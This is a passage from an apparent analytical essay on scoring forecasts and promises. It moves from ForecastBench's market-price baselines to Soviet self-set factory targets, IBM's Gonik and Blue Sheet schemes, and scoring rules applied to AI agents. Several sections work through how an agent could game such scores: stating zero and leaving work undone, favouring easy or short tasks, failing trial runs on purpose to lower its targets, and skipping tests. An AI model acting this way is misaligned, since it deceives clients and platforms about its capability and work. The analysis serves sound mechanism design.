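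Vaticinus Research therefore measured how much a model's forecast adds to the market price. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and compared the fit. Over 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts, the average gain was about 0.001 in the log score, so the combined prediction gave what happened only about 0.1 percent more probability. Newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters' gain was about 0.09, or 9 percent more probability, but that comes from a single round. Some outside entries that did their own research scored a little higher than the plain models, though Vaticinus Research treats this as a hypothesis.

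Dominus's reanalysis, from August 2026, compared 527 entries with the market price and found a similar result. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entrants were shown. That overstates the result a little, because the test uses the adjusted score, which is based on the price on the due date, ten days later. On questions where both prices are known, the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one.

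Dominus also calculated that an entrant who submitted the old price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. FRI had run some of its own models with and without the price. Seeing it raised their typical score on market questions from 51.5 to 68.1, which was still lower than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

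Only two entries came close to showing they could beat the market. The system from Cassi AI, a company that builds AI forecasters, beat the due-date price by 0.022 on average, and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017. Each result would be statistically significant at the usual threshold if tested alone. Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. But FRI had singled out Cassi for its high rank on much of the same data, so the test still favours it. Murphy's agent, which is also given the price, scored 83.8 on 200 market questions from late 2025, compared with 81.5 for the price itself, but the difference could be chance.

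The reanalysis also found a fault in the adjustment. When the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.30, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.20. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives forecasters too much credit on questions the market got wrong. Part of this effect is automatic, because a forecaster who is merely less confident than the market loses less when the market is badly wrong. But Dominus also sorted questions by price before looking at outcomes, and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50 percent. The difference between the extreme groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. If entrants could pick their questions, the average entrant could gain under this adjustment by picking those with prices near 50 percent.

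This had little effect on the human comparison. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the groups differed by only 0.013, and allowing for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their lead by less than 0.001. The changing average difficulty had a more visible effect. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market had not changed. The index fell because it includes the average difficulty, which had risen by 37 percent as new questions resolved.

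In reply to some of Dominus's questions, FRI defended the due-date price as the right standard for the tournament leaderboard, because entrants there may use tools and can look up current information. FRI keeps a separate baseline leaderboard for models without tools, which it plans to retire. On that leaderboard, it estimates the difficulty of market questions with the fixed-effects model instead. Dominus acknowledges that FRI had already disclosed every effect in the reanalysis. Bastani and colleagues had described the copying and noted that models could do better by checking current prices.

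### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) projected that models would match them around November 2026. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above them on market questions, the first AI system from a named maker to do so.

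For Cassi, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be common if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The other systems' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with too little data can miss a real difference, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. FRI described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming the superforecasters.

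Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in a post titled *Not So Fast*. It said FRI had compared improving machines with forecasts from July 2024 by people, most of whom worked alone and hardly updated their predictions. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The post also said FRI had left open whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices. The company's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, notes that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do.

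The company has an interest in the outcome, but its first objection is sound. FRI's comparison on market questions assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since then, perhaps because AI systems trade in them, the newer systems deserve more credit than the comparison gives them. They deserve less if the newer questions leave more room for improvement. FRI itself warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

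When people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, their scores need no difficulty adjustment. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in Metaculus's contest for early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions and outperformed the leading bots. This comparison covers only questions that resolve within a few months.

### Other ways to allow for difficulty

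Item response theory (IRT), which estimates ability and difficulty together, also works for forecasts. *An IRT forecasting model* replaces ability with a forecaster's expertise and test items with events, and puts both on one scale. The fixed-effects model assumes that a hard question adds the same penalty for everyone. An IRT model can also let events differ in how well they separate good forecasters from bad ones. According to Vaticinus Research, Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, uses an IRT model to give less weight to questions that barely separate its entrants.

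Both kinds of model need forecasters to have answered some of the same questions. An item response model also needs more answers per event, because it estimates a discrimination as well as a difficulty for each one. Neither model would distinguish a copier from an expert.

Another method needs no other forecasters. Someone who states a probability of q and believes it expects a penalty of q(1 − q). If their actual average penalty is much higher than their forecasts imply, the forecasts were overconfident. An honest agent's actual and expected penalties match on average for both A and C, so choosing A brings no advantage.

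This works as a check on honesty, but it makes a poor score. When the true probability is p, the expected gap between the actual and the implied penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (q − p)(2q − 1).

If a lower gap counts as better, an agent does best by understating its chances. On task B, the best report is 0.65 instead of 0.8, which gives a gap of −0.045. If a platform wants the gap to be as close to zero as possible, an agent can report 0.5 every time, because 2q − 1 is then zero whatever its true chance of success. The gap also doesn't measure ability. The stronger agent that honestly gives itself a 50 percent chance at C and the weaker one that honestly gives itself 5 percent both get a gap of zero.

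Ideally, a forecast would be compared with the true probability, but nobody knows that for real events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking about simulated worlds, such as a city-building game. They pause the simulation, give the model a report on its state, and then run the simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point. If a fire breaks out in 300 of the runs, its probability is 0.3, and a forecast of 0.4 gets an excess Brier score of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Neither luck nor the term p(1 − p) affects this score.

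Some worlds were still much harder than others. On questions with middling probabilities in the city game, 17 of 24 models beat a simple base rate (how often the same thing happened in other cities). In a strategy game, none did, and the best model had an excess score of 0.103, against 0.074 for the base rate. A fair coin is the worst possible question under the Brier score but one of the best under the excess score, because anyone can state its probability exactly. Even when the scoring uses true probabilities, then, a forecaster who could choose among worlds would have reason to pick the easier ones.

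### From forecasts to promises

The selection results also apply to promises. To get a low average Brier score, an agent that attaches honest probabilities to its promises should skip the same questions as any other forecaster. Giving every agent the same tasks would help for the same reason FRI's shared rounds do.

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment suits promise scores less well, because it measures how hard an event is to predict, while a promise score must account for how hard a task is to do. A task that agents fail 98 percent of the time is as easy to predict as task A. Each ForecastBench question also has a single outcome, which every entrant tries to predict. When ten agents promise the same repair, there are ten outcomes, so agents forecasting their own success are answering different questions.

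Control over the outcome causes the most trouble. Suppose a market prices an agent's chance of success at 0.98 for task A, 0.80 for B and 0.50 for C, all correct if the agent works. The agent can work and state those figures, or state zero and do nothing. This is how much lower its expected penalty would be if it did nothing:

| Task | Gain under the Brier score | Gain under the adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
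| A | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The plain Brier score already favours idleness, as the task C example showed. The adjustment makes idleness far more attractive on easy tasks, because the agent's failure makes the market badly wrong and the agent gets credit for predicting that failure. An election forecaster cannot make the market wrong in this way. If traders saw the agent's forecast of zero before the platform recorded the price, the price would fall and the gain would disappear, but the agent would still have no reason to work.

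Compulsory forecasts would not get agents to do hard tasks either. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer nearly every question, so they have to forecast hard events. Under the same rule, an agent could honestly forecast a zero chance of finishing each hard task and then leave it undone. A platform would have to give credit for finishing tasks as well as for predicting whether they will be finished.

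The lesson of the copied prices does apply to self-forecasts. If a client can see that an agent has kept 80 percent of its promises of B, the client learns nothing more when the agent forecasts 0.8 for every job. Self-forecasts are useful if they show which jobs the agent is likely to fail, so a platform should compare them with the forecasts a stranger could make from the agent's public record. Whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to beat those forecasts is a separate question. If an agent does beat them, its client can use its self-forecasts to send the doubtful jobs elsewhere, even if its fulfilment rate is no better than anyone else's.

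## Bonuses for self-set targets in Soviet factories and at IBM Brazil

Soviet planners wanted factories to produce as much as they could and to announce in advance how much that would be. A tractor plant cannot plan its year without knowing how much steel will arrive. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that a shortage of goods like steel can be disastrous, while an unexpected surplus is almost useless. So the planners could not drop targets and pay only for output.

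Under the usual system, a factory earned a bonus for beating its target and lost money for missing it. Managers knew better than the planners what their factories could make, and lower targets were easier to beat, so managers understated their capacity. Planners had to hire experts to check, and the two sides still argued about the figure. A reform that began in 1971 and was compulsory for every enterprise let factories choose their own targets and paid them more for choosing higher ones.

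### The bonus formula

The planners first give the factory a starting target T and a starting bonus B. The factory then promises an output F, which may be higher or lower than T, and this changes its planned bonus:

planned bonus = B + β(F − T)

At the end of the year, the planners compare the actual output, y, with the promise:

final bonus = planned bonus + α(y − F) if y is at least F

final bonus = planned bonus − γ(F − y) if y is below F

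Each promised unit earns β, each unit above the promise earns α, and each unit below it costs γ. The scheme works only if α < β < γ.

Suppose T is 100, B is 50, and the rates are α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 1.0. The table shows the bonus for a factory that knows it will make 120 units, and the average bonus for a factory whose output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 140.

| Promise | Bonus if output is certain to be 120 | Average bonus if output is between 100 and 140 |
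|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 54 |
| 110 | 56 | 55 |
| 120 | 58 | 54 |
| 130 | 52 | 51 |
| 140 | 46 | 46 |

A factory that knows how much it will produce earns the largest bonus by promising exactly that amount. If a factory that will produce 120 units promises only 100, the other 20 earn 0.2 each instead of 0.4. If it promises 140, the 20 extra units add 0.4 each to the planned bonus, but the factory then loses 1.0 for each of them it doesn't produce.

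The factory with uncertain output does best to promise 110, which is below its average of 120. To see why, consider what happens when it raises its promise by one unit. If output turns out high enough, that unit earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If output falls short, the factory gains β and loses γ, a net loss of γ − β. Let M be the chance of missing the promise. The factory should keep raising its promise until the expected gain and loss are equal:

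(1 − M)(β − α) = M(γ − β)

M = (β − α) ÷ (γ − α)

With these rates, M is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter. The factory promises the output it expects to miss one time in four, so it keeps its promise three times in four.

The formula rewards honest forecasts of a quantity, as a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of a probability. Unlike a Brier score, the bonus also gives an agent a reason to work, because it always rises with output. A factory that promised nothing and made nothing would get a bonus of 10 instead of 58.

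### The designer sets the fulfilment rate

The chance that a factory keeps its promise depends only on the three rates, so the designer effectively chooses that chance by setting them. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.4, factories keep half their promises if the penalty is 0.6 and 90 percent if it is 2.2. The Lean Construction Institute's recommended range of 75 to 90 percent would correspond to penalties between 1.0 and 2.2.

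The official Soviet standards required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it. If both differences were exactly 30 percent, a factory would promise its median output and miss half the time. Because the standards set only minimum differences, they allowed almost any fulfilment rate above 23 percent.

Weitzman suggests setting each rate in proportion to what a unit is worth to the economy. The rate β should reflect the value of a unit that others can plan on, α the value of an unexpected unit, and γ the loss from being one unit short. The penalty should be high for raw materials, because a missing tonne of steel can stop work in several other factories. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

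Two things can raise the fulfilment rate above the designer's figure. A manager who dislikes risk will promise less and keep the promise more often. A factory may also make up a shortfall by working harder. If the extra work costs 0.6 per unit, the factory will do it rather than pay a penalty of 1.0. It can then promise more, and the best promise comes from the same formula with 0.6 in place of the penalty. The factory in the table would promise 120 instead of 110 and always deliver at least that much.

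The incentive to be honest can also be weak. In the table, promising the minimum of 100 reduces the uncertain factory's bonus by only 1 unit out of 55. Doubling all three rates would double that loss without changing the best promise, but it would also make the factory's bonus more variable.

### The ratchet effect

The discussion so far assumes that the starting target is fixed. If planners raise it whenever a factory does well, the factory has a reason to produce less than it could. This is known as the ratchet effect.

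Suppose the planners set each year's starting target equal to the previous year's output and leave the starting bonus at 50. An extra promised unit then earns the factory 0.4 this year and costs it 0.4 next year. If the factory values next year's bonus at 0.9 times this year's, the unit is worth only 0.04 to it. An unpromised unit earns 0.2 now and costs the equivalent of 0.36, a net loss of 0.16, so a factory that has already met its promise does better to stop producing.

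Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models a factory that weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later. The size of the effect depends on how strongly targets respond to output. If planners move the target a share k of the way from its old level to the latest output, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one, an extra promised unit is worth

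β(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − k))

to the factory once it counts all later years. With δ at 0.9, this comes to 0.07 if planners move the target halfway and 0.21 if they move it a tenth of the way. Even that gentle adjustment removes nearly half the original reward of 0.4.

The Soviet reform was supposed to limit the problem by fixing all the targets and rates at the start of each five-year plan. In his 1976 article, Weitzman thought this would make the ratchet effect much milder, but the result depends on how planners set the next plan's targets. If they use average output over the five years, an extra promised unit in the final year is worth about 0.11 to the factory, compared with 0.04 under yearly resetting. If they use only the final year, that unit raises five later targets and leaves the factory worse off by the equivalent of 1.47, so the factory benefits from keeping its final-year output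 low.

Planners also find it hard to leave targets alone. Once they learn that a factory can make 140 units, they will be tempted to demand 140, and the factory's managers know this when they decide how much to make. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study planners who cannot commit themselves in advance. They report that Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, found the Soviet scheme generally better than fixed targets, but they note that his analysis, like Weitzman's in 1980, assumes that planners commit themselves.

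Early reports from Soviet practice give some reason to doubt that commitment. According to Weitzman, some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying the procedure, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply the formula in unforeseen circumstances. The instructions were vague and allowed them to reassign targets in extraordinary situations. Authorities had also adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises, which penalizes success much as a ratchet does. These scattered reports from the first few years do not show whether factories' promises became more honest.

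Bhaskar (2014) notes that the ratchet effect arises in capitalist firms as well as planned economies, for example when new equipment arrives and neither the firm nor its workers know what to expect from it. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments that found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market and almost none with it. A likely reason is that competition lets a worker who has shown what she can do take a better offer if her employer raises the target or cuts her pay.

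Raising targets after a good year does not always discourage effort either. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) uses annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after good performance, but managers who had done well then rated their new targets as easier to meet. This could happen if, for example, a manager's unit improved by 10 percent and the target rose by only 5 percent. The pattern was stronger where the firm could credibly make long-term commitments, as the theory predicts.

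### Gonik's scheme for IBM's sales force

In 1978, Jacob Gonik described a similar scheme that IBM used for its salespeople in Brazil. The company wanted to pay for sales and for effort in territories where selling was hard, and it needed good forecasts for planning. It could adjust each territory's quota for difficulty, but only the salesperson knew how much the territory could yield, and salespeople would forecast low if their forecasts set their quotas.

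Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, writes Gonik's scheme as a formula with the same structure as the Soviet one. The salesperson forecasts sales and earns more for a higher forecast. The salesperson then gains a little for each sale above the forecast and loses more for each sale short of it. A company with several territories can measure both the forecast and the sales as percentages of each territory's quota.

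In an example with invented rates, the salesperson earns $10 for each percentage point forecast, plus $5 for each point sold above the forecast, and loses $15 for each point short of it.

| Forecast (% of quota) | Pay if sales reach 80% | Pay if sales reach 100% | Pay if sales reach 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $700 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 120 | $600 | $900 | $1,200 |

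In each column, the accurate forecast pays the most. In each row, pay rises with sales, so a salesperson who forecast too low still has a reason to keep selling. Someone who sells 20 machines in a poor region with a quota of 20 earns as much as someone who sells 100 in a rich region with a quota of 100.

The scheme rewards honest forecasts once the quota is set, but salespeople can still gain by understating their territory's potential beforehand. If the salesperson in the poor region can talk the quota down from 20 machines to 16, accurately forecasting and selling 20 will bring $1,250 instead of $1,000. Chen says Gonik reported that the scheme worked well at IBM Brazil, but Gonik had designed it himself.

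### Offering a choice of contracts

Economists often suggest offering the salesperson a menu of contracts instead, and learning from which one they choose. Each contract in Chen's version has a fixed salary and a commission on sales. A salesperson who expects a good year will accept a lower salary in exchange for a higher commission.

In his model, sales are the sum of the salesperson's effort, the state of the market and chance. The salesperson knows whether the market is strong or weak, while the firm sees only which contract the salesperson chooses and the final sales. The firm must also decide how much to produce before it knows demand. It sells any surplus at a loss and pays for emergency production to cover any shortfall.

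In one of the cases he studied, a salesperson who makes no effort sells an average of 3 units in a strong market and 2 in a weak one. By his formulas, the best menu offers a choice between a flat salary and a contract that pays 2.64 less in salary plus a commission of 0.8 per unit. In a strong market, the salesperson takes the commission contract, works, and sells 3.8 units on average. The commission comes to 3.04, which is 0.40 more than the salary given up and just enough to make up for the effort and risk. In a weak market, the salesperson takes the flat salary because the commission contract would pay 0.40 less on average.

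Chen compared Gonik's scheme with the menu in 81 numerical cases, choosing the best rates for each. Gonik's scheme earned the firm 4.27 percent less than the menu on average. A single commission contract, which gives the firm no information about the market, earned 3.97 percent less than Gonik's scheme. Chen thinks the menu earns more because it can get more effort from the salesperson in a strong market, while under Gonik's scheme the salesperson works equally hard in strong and weak markets.

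The menu achieves this by not rewarding effort in weak markets. When both markets are equally likely, the best commission for the weak market falls to zero once the gap between the markets reaches 1 unit, and the gap was at least that large in all 81 cases. The salesperson in a weak market therefore always took a flat salary and made no effort. That may maximize profit in the model, but it conflicts with Gonik's aim of rewarding hard work in tough territories.

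The comparison also covers only one salesperson, one territory and two possible markets. As Chen acknowledges, Gonik's scheme stays simpler as a company grows. Each new territory needs only one more number, its quota, while a menu needs a salary and a commission for every possible state of the new market. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* adds that Chen did not show that either approach is the best possible pay scheme. It studies salespeople who differ in how precisely they can forecast, and finds that some schemes get honest forecasts from them but pay less when sales are higher. A firm using such a scheme would have to watch for salespeople who delay or hide orders.

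### Measuring an AI agent's output on one scale

A bonus for self-set targets could also discourage an AI agent from choosing easy tasks, if the platform measures output by its value to the user. Suppose an agent has a hundred weeks to work on the tasks from the first example and makes a single promise about the total value it will deliver. With rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and no starting target or starting bonus, the stronger agent would work on C and promise about 940 units, for an average bonus of about 375. If it worked on A, it would promise about 97 units and its average bonus would be about 39. The weaker agent would do best to work on A and promise about 88 units. Both agents would keep their promises about three times in four, so the platform could tell them apart by the size of their promises but no longer by their fulfilment rates.

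The result is less useful for a single job. Task C is worth 20 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the stronger agent has a 50 percent chance of success. Promising 20 would lose the agent 2 units of bonus on average, while promising nothing and attempting C anyway would earn it 2. Its best bonus is 1 from B and 0.38 from A, so it would still attempt C, as the user wants. But the user would have no promise to plan around, and would learn more from an honest self-forecast of 50 percent.

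If the platform counts completed tasks instead of adding up their value, the agent goes back to A. Weitzman's model avoids this problem by assuming that a factory's inputs and mix of products are fixed. Steel measured by the tonne comes close to meeting that assumption, but software repairs and legal memos do not, so the platform would need a reliable value for each one. For a single job, the platform could also measure time, with the agent promising a completion date.

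The agent must also be unable to influence its starting target. With β at 0.4, an agent that gets its target lowered by 20 units gains 8 units of bonus without extra work. If the platform sets the target from a trial run, the agent can do badly in the trial on purpose. If the platform uses the agent's past output, the ratchet effect returns. A target based on a reference pool is safer, as long as the owner cannot fill the pool with weak copies. Programs that pay people to save electricity have a similar problem with manipulated baselines.

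A platform can avoid the problem by giving every agent the same target and never changing it, but it will pay large bonuses to strong agents for work they could do easily. It may also struggle to keep the target fixed when owners switch to better models. If it raises the target after each upgrade, owners have a reason to hide upgrades and let the agent's output rise slowly.

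## IBM's Blue Sheets: scoring workers on predictions of their own completion time

In 2009, IBM began scoring people on predictions of effort in its internal IT projects. A project manager assigned a task to a developer, designer or tester and predicted how much effort it would need. A form called a Blue Sheet recorded this prediction beside the actual completion time. IBM used the forms to score both workers and managers, and recognized the top scorers.

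In *Predicting Your Own Effort* (2012), Bacon, Chen and colleagues found some evidence in the Blue Sheets that workers and managers were colluding, but they could not draw strong conclusions because much of the information was self-reported. A worker and manager could collude by agreeing on a longer prediction than the task needed, with the worker then taking exactly that long. Both would look like excellent forecasters, but the company would get its software later.

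### Four properties

Bacon and colleagues model one worker, one manager and one task. The worker and manager each have some private information about how long the task will take at the worker's best effort. The worker first talks to the manager, who then predicts a completion time, x̂. The worker does the task and finishes at time x′. She can't beat her best effort, but she can work slowly or pretend she hasn't finished, up to a maximum time beyond which everyone would know she was slacking. The company sees only x̂ and x′ and must base both people's scores on them.

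A good scoring system would have four properties:

- The worker tells the manager everything she knows about the likely completion time.
- The manager predicts the mean, which is the average time the task would take at best effort, given what both of them know.
- The worker finishes as soon as she can, whatever the prediction was.
- The two of them cannot raise their combined score by colluding.

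IBM's existing scores had none of these properties, according to Bacon and colleagues.

One plausible system gives the worker a score of 2x̂ − x′ and the manager a score of b − (x̂ − x′)², where b is a constant. The worker loses a point for each extra hour she takes, so she has a reason to be quick. The manager loses the square of the error, so the best prediction is the mean completion time. But the worker also gains two points for each hour the manager adds to the prediction, so she has a reason not to tell the manager when she knows a task is easy.

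Suppose b is 100 and a task is equally likely to take 4 or 8 hours at best effort, so the mean is 6 hours. The table shows the average scores from three plans. The last column gives the scores under a better rule, derived below.

| Plan | Worker | Manager | Combined | Better rule (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 6, work at full speed | 6 | 96 | 102 | 116 |
| Predict 9, work at full speed | 12 | 87 | 99 | 107 |
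| Predict 9, finish at exactly 9 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 101 |

If the worker and the manager collude, as in the last row, both score more than they would by being honest, and the task takes 9 hours instead of an average of 6. The worker would score even more under the second plan, but at the manager's expense.

### Making delay unprofitable

The better rule starts from the manager's squared error. With a positive weight c, it expands to

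−c(x̂ − x′)² = −cx′² + 2cx′x̂ − cx̂²

The first term on the right does not contain the prediction. Replacing it with any other function of the actual time, f(x′), therefore leaves the best prediction unchanged. This gives a family of rules:

score = f(x′) + 2cx′x̂ − cx̂²

If the task takes μ hours on average, the average score is the average of f(x′), plus cμ², minus c(x̂ − μ)². The prediction affects only the last term, so the average score is highest when x̂ = μ.

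The company can now choose f to discourage delay. As the finishing time gets later, the score changes at a rate of f′(x′) + 2cx̂ per hour, where f′ is the slope of f. The second part is positive, so f must fall fast enough to outweigh it for every possible prediction:

f′(x′) ≤ −2c × maximum time

Suppose the maximum is 10 hours and c is 1. The slope must then be −20 or steeper, and f(x′) = 200 − 20x′ satisfies this. If the manager predicts 6 hours and the worker finishes in 6, the score is 80 + 72 − 36 = 116. If she takes 8 hours, the score is 40 + 96 − 36 = 100, which is 16 points lower. With the same prediction, a worker who could finish in 4 hours would gain 4 points by waiting until hour 6 if she were scored on squared error alone, but would lose 16 under the new rule.

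Giving this score to both people also deals with the other two properties. The worker now benefits from an accurate prediction, so she has no reason to hide what she knows. Because the two scores are identical, whatever is best for one is best for the pair. In the table, the honest plan now scores highest.

Bacon and colleagues prove that every differentiable rule with all four properties has a similar form. The general version replaces the square with any convex function G, meaning one whose slope never falls:

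score = f(x′) + G(x̂) + (x′ − x̂)G′(x̂)

The worker and the manager can be scored with different versions of the rule, as long as delay never raises the worker's score or the combined score. Bacon and colleagues planned to pilot a system based on this work and compare it with IBM's existing one.

### What the model takes for granted

In this model, slacking can benefit the worker only through her score. If saving an hour took effort she valued at 5 points, it would still be worth her while when the prediction was 6, because finishing an hour sooner would earn her 8 points. It would not be when the prediction was 9, because she would earn only 2. Bacon and colleagues assume that pay and promotion already encourage hard work, so the scores only need to avoid discouraging it.

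Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, give some support to this approach. They model two employees who work on a project while trading on whether it will succeed. The employees forecast honestly when hard work brings them either a net reward or a net cost outside the market, within a certain range. They work hard in the first case and slack off in the second, as they would without the market. The market can distort both effort and forecasts when the employees would otherwise be indifferent between working and slacking, which is the case Bacon and colleagues study.

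People may also care what their predictions lead to. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall. If the true chance of rain is 0.5 and the mayor's threshold is 0.6, stating 0.6 worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.01. Boutilier proposes that the mayor pay the forecaster enough to offset the lost benefit when the ceremony stays outdoors, which requires the mayor to know how large that benefit is. A client who hired agents by their self-forecasts would likewise have to compensate the agents it turned away, and some might then apply just to collect the money.

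Updated predictions are also hard to score. A worker learns more about a task as she does it, so a company might want to score her later predictions too. If it averaged the scores of all her predictions, she and the manager could improve the average by submitting dozens just before she finished. If it asked for a prediction at fixed intervals, she might slow down to fit in another one. Bacon and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

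The model also assumes that workers can report a task as complete only when it is. Blue Sheets recorded the quality of the work, but workers assessed it themselves. A score that rewards speed would encourage a worker to skip tests if she could do so without anyone noticing.

### Short tasks score higher

Workers in the model do not choose their tasks. Bacon and colleagues leave open how a scoring system would affect the tasks that teams take on, including whether teams would favour predictable ones. The formula for the average score answers much of this question. With an honest prediction and the f used above, it becomes

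average score = 200 − 20μ + μ² = 100 + (10 − μ)²

This version uses only the mean, so it gives no advantage to predictable tasks. A task that always takes 6 hours earns an average of 116 points, the same as one that is equally likely to take 4 or 8. This holds because f is a straight line. If the company had kept the −cx′² term in f, uncertain tasks would score lower.

But short tasks earn more points than long ones. A two-hour task earns an average of 164 points and an eight-hour task earns 104. In a 40-hour week, a team could earn 3,280 points from twenty short tasks or 520 from five long ones. A team could therefore score higher by spending the week on short tasks, such as renaming buttons, than on long ones, such as fixing security flaws, even when the long ones matter more.

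Changing f would not help, because any f that discourages delay also favors short tasks. Suppose one task always takes d hours longer than another. To keep workers from gaining points by delaying, f must fall by at least 2c × maximum time for each extra hour, so the longer task loses at least 2cd × maximum time. The cμ² term adds back only cd times the sum of the two means, which is less because both means are below the maximum. A steeper f discourages delay more but also favors short tasks more. With f(x′) = 400 − 40x′, the gap between the two-hour task and the eight-hour task grows from 60 points to 180.

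Lowering all the scores creates a different problem. If scores are negative, a worker may rather spend ten hours on a task that earns −2 than one hour on a task that earns −1, because finishing early would bring her more tasks with negative scores. Scores that are always positive avoid this, but they encourage workers to divide tasks into more scored pieces.

The company could instead add a fixed number of points to each task. This would not affect a worker who had already started. An extra 60 points would make the eight-hour task worth as much as the two-hour one, and an extra 552 would make it worth as much per hour. But the company would need to know in advance how long each task takes. The worker often knows this best, and she would have a reason to exaggerate it, much as IBM's salespeople in Brazil had a reason to push for lower quotas.

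### Rules that never reward sabotage

The same approach works for forecasts of success or failure. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo study forecasters who can influence the events they forecast. A market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism, for example, and a company's internal market on a product release could reward sabotage. They call a rule principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster an incentive to harm the principal, the person or organization that wants the forecast.

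For a single promise, a success bonus of one point makes the Brier score principal-aligned. With q as the stated probability and o as the outcome (1 or 0), a version where higher is better is

score = o + 1 − (q − o)²

Once the agent has stated q, it scores 2q more for succeeding than for failing, so it never gains by failing. The bonus does not depend on q, so the best forecast is still the true probability of success, p. An agent that forecasts honestly scores 1 + p² on average.

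This removes the reward for idleness in the first example. An agent that promises task C, states a probability of zero and does nothing scores 1.00. If it works on the task and honestly states 0.5, it averages 1.25. But it would average 1.64 on task B and 1.96 on task A, so it still scores highest by promising the easy task.

Paying many forecasters in this way is expensive. Some prediction markets pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. Under the Brier score, a developer who lowers the stated chance of an on-time release from 0.9 to 0.1 gains 0.8 points if the release is late and loses 0.8 if it is on time. An on-time bonus of 1.6 points would remove the developer's incentive to delay, but everyone else who could delay the release might need a similar bonus. Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that, in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned mechanism relative to one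 without this protection grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

### Selling the agent shares in the result

A principal-aligned rule can still favour easy tasks because it only has to prevent harm within each task. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the choice between actions. In their model, an expert recommends an action to a principal and predicts its result. An expert paid only for accuracy will recommend the action whose result is easiest to predict, even if that result is certain to be bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the rules that avoid this amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

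An agent that chooses its own task is in much the same position as the expert. Suppose it states the expected value of its work, v, and the user later measures the actual value, y. One rule of this type pays the agent

vy − v²/2

This is like selling the agent v shares that each pay y. The share price rises from zero to v as the agent buys, so the agent does best to stop when the price reaches a share's expected value. On task C, which has a 50 percent chance of a result worth 20, the agent buys 10 shares for 50 in total. They pay 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its average profit is 50. Its average profit would be 8 on task B and 0.48 on task A, so it chooses C, as the user wants. If the user knows that success is worth 20, they can also infer the agent's 50 percent chance of success from its stated value of 10.

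The payment has the same form as the Blue Sheet score, with c equal to one half, no f, and value in place of hours. It favours large results, whereas the Blue Sheet score favours short tasks. To use it, the user must be able to measure each result's value. The agent must also be able to pay, because it loses 50 whenever it fails at C. An agent that couldn't pay could disappear and return under a new name.

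When a task has more than two possible results, the expected value does not determine the chance of each one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can strictly reward accurate forecasts of those chances without sometimes distorting the choice of action. Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can avoid this distortion if it knows that any two options differ in expected value by at least some minimum amount. The principal can then add a reward for accuracy that is too small to change which option is best.

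Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that scoring several advisers against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes their incentive to steer the principal toward predictable actions. The method suits promises less well, because an adviser who also does the work could fail on purpose and gain points from the others' mistaken forecasts.

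## Language models that forecast their own success

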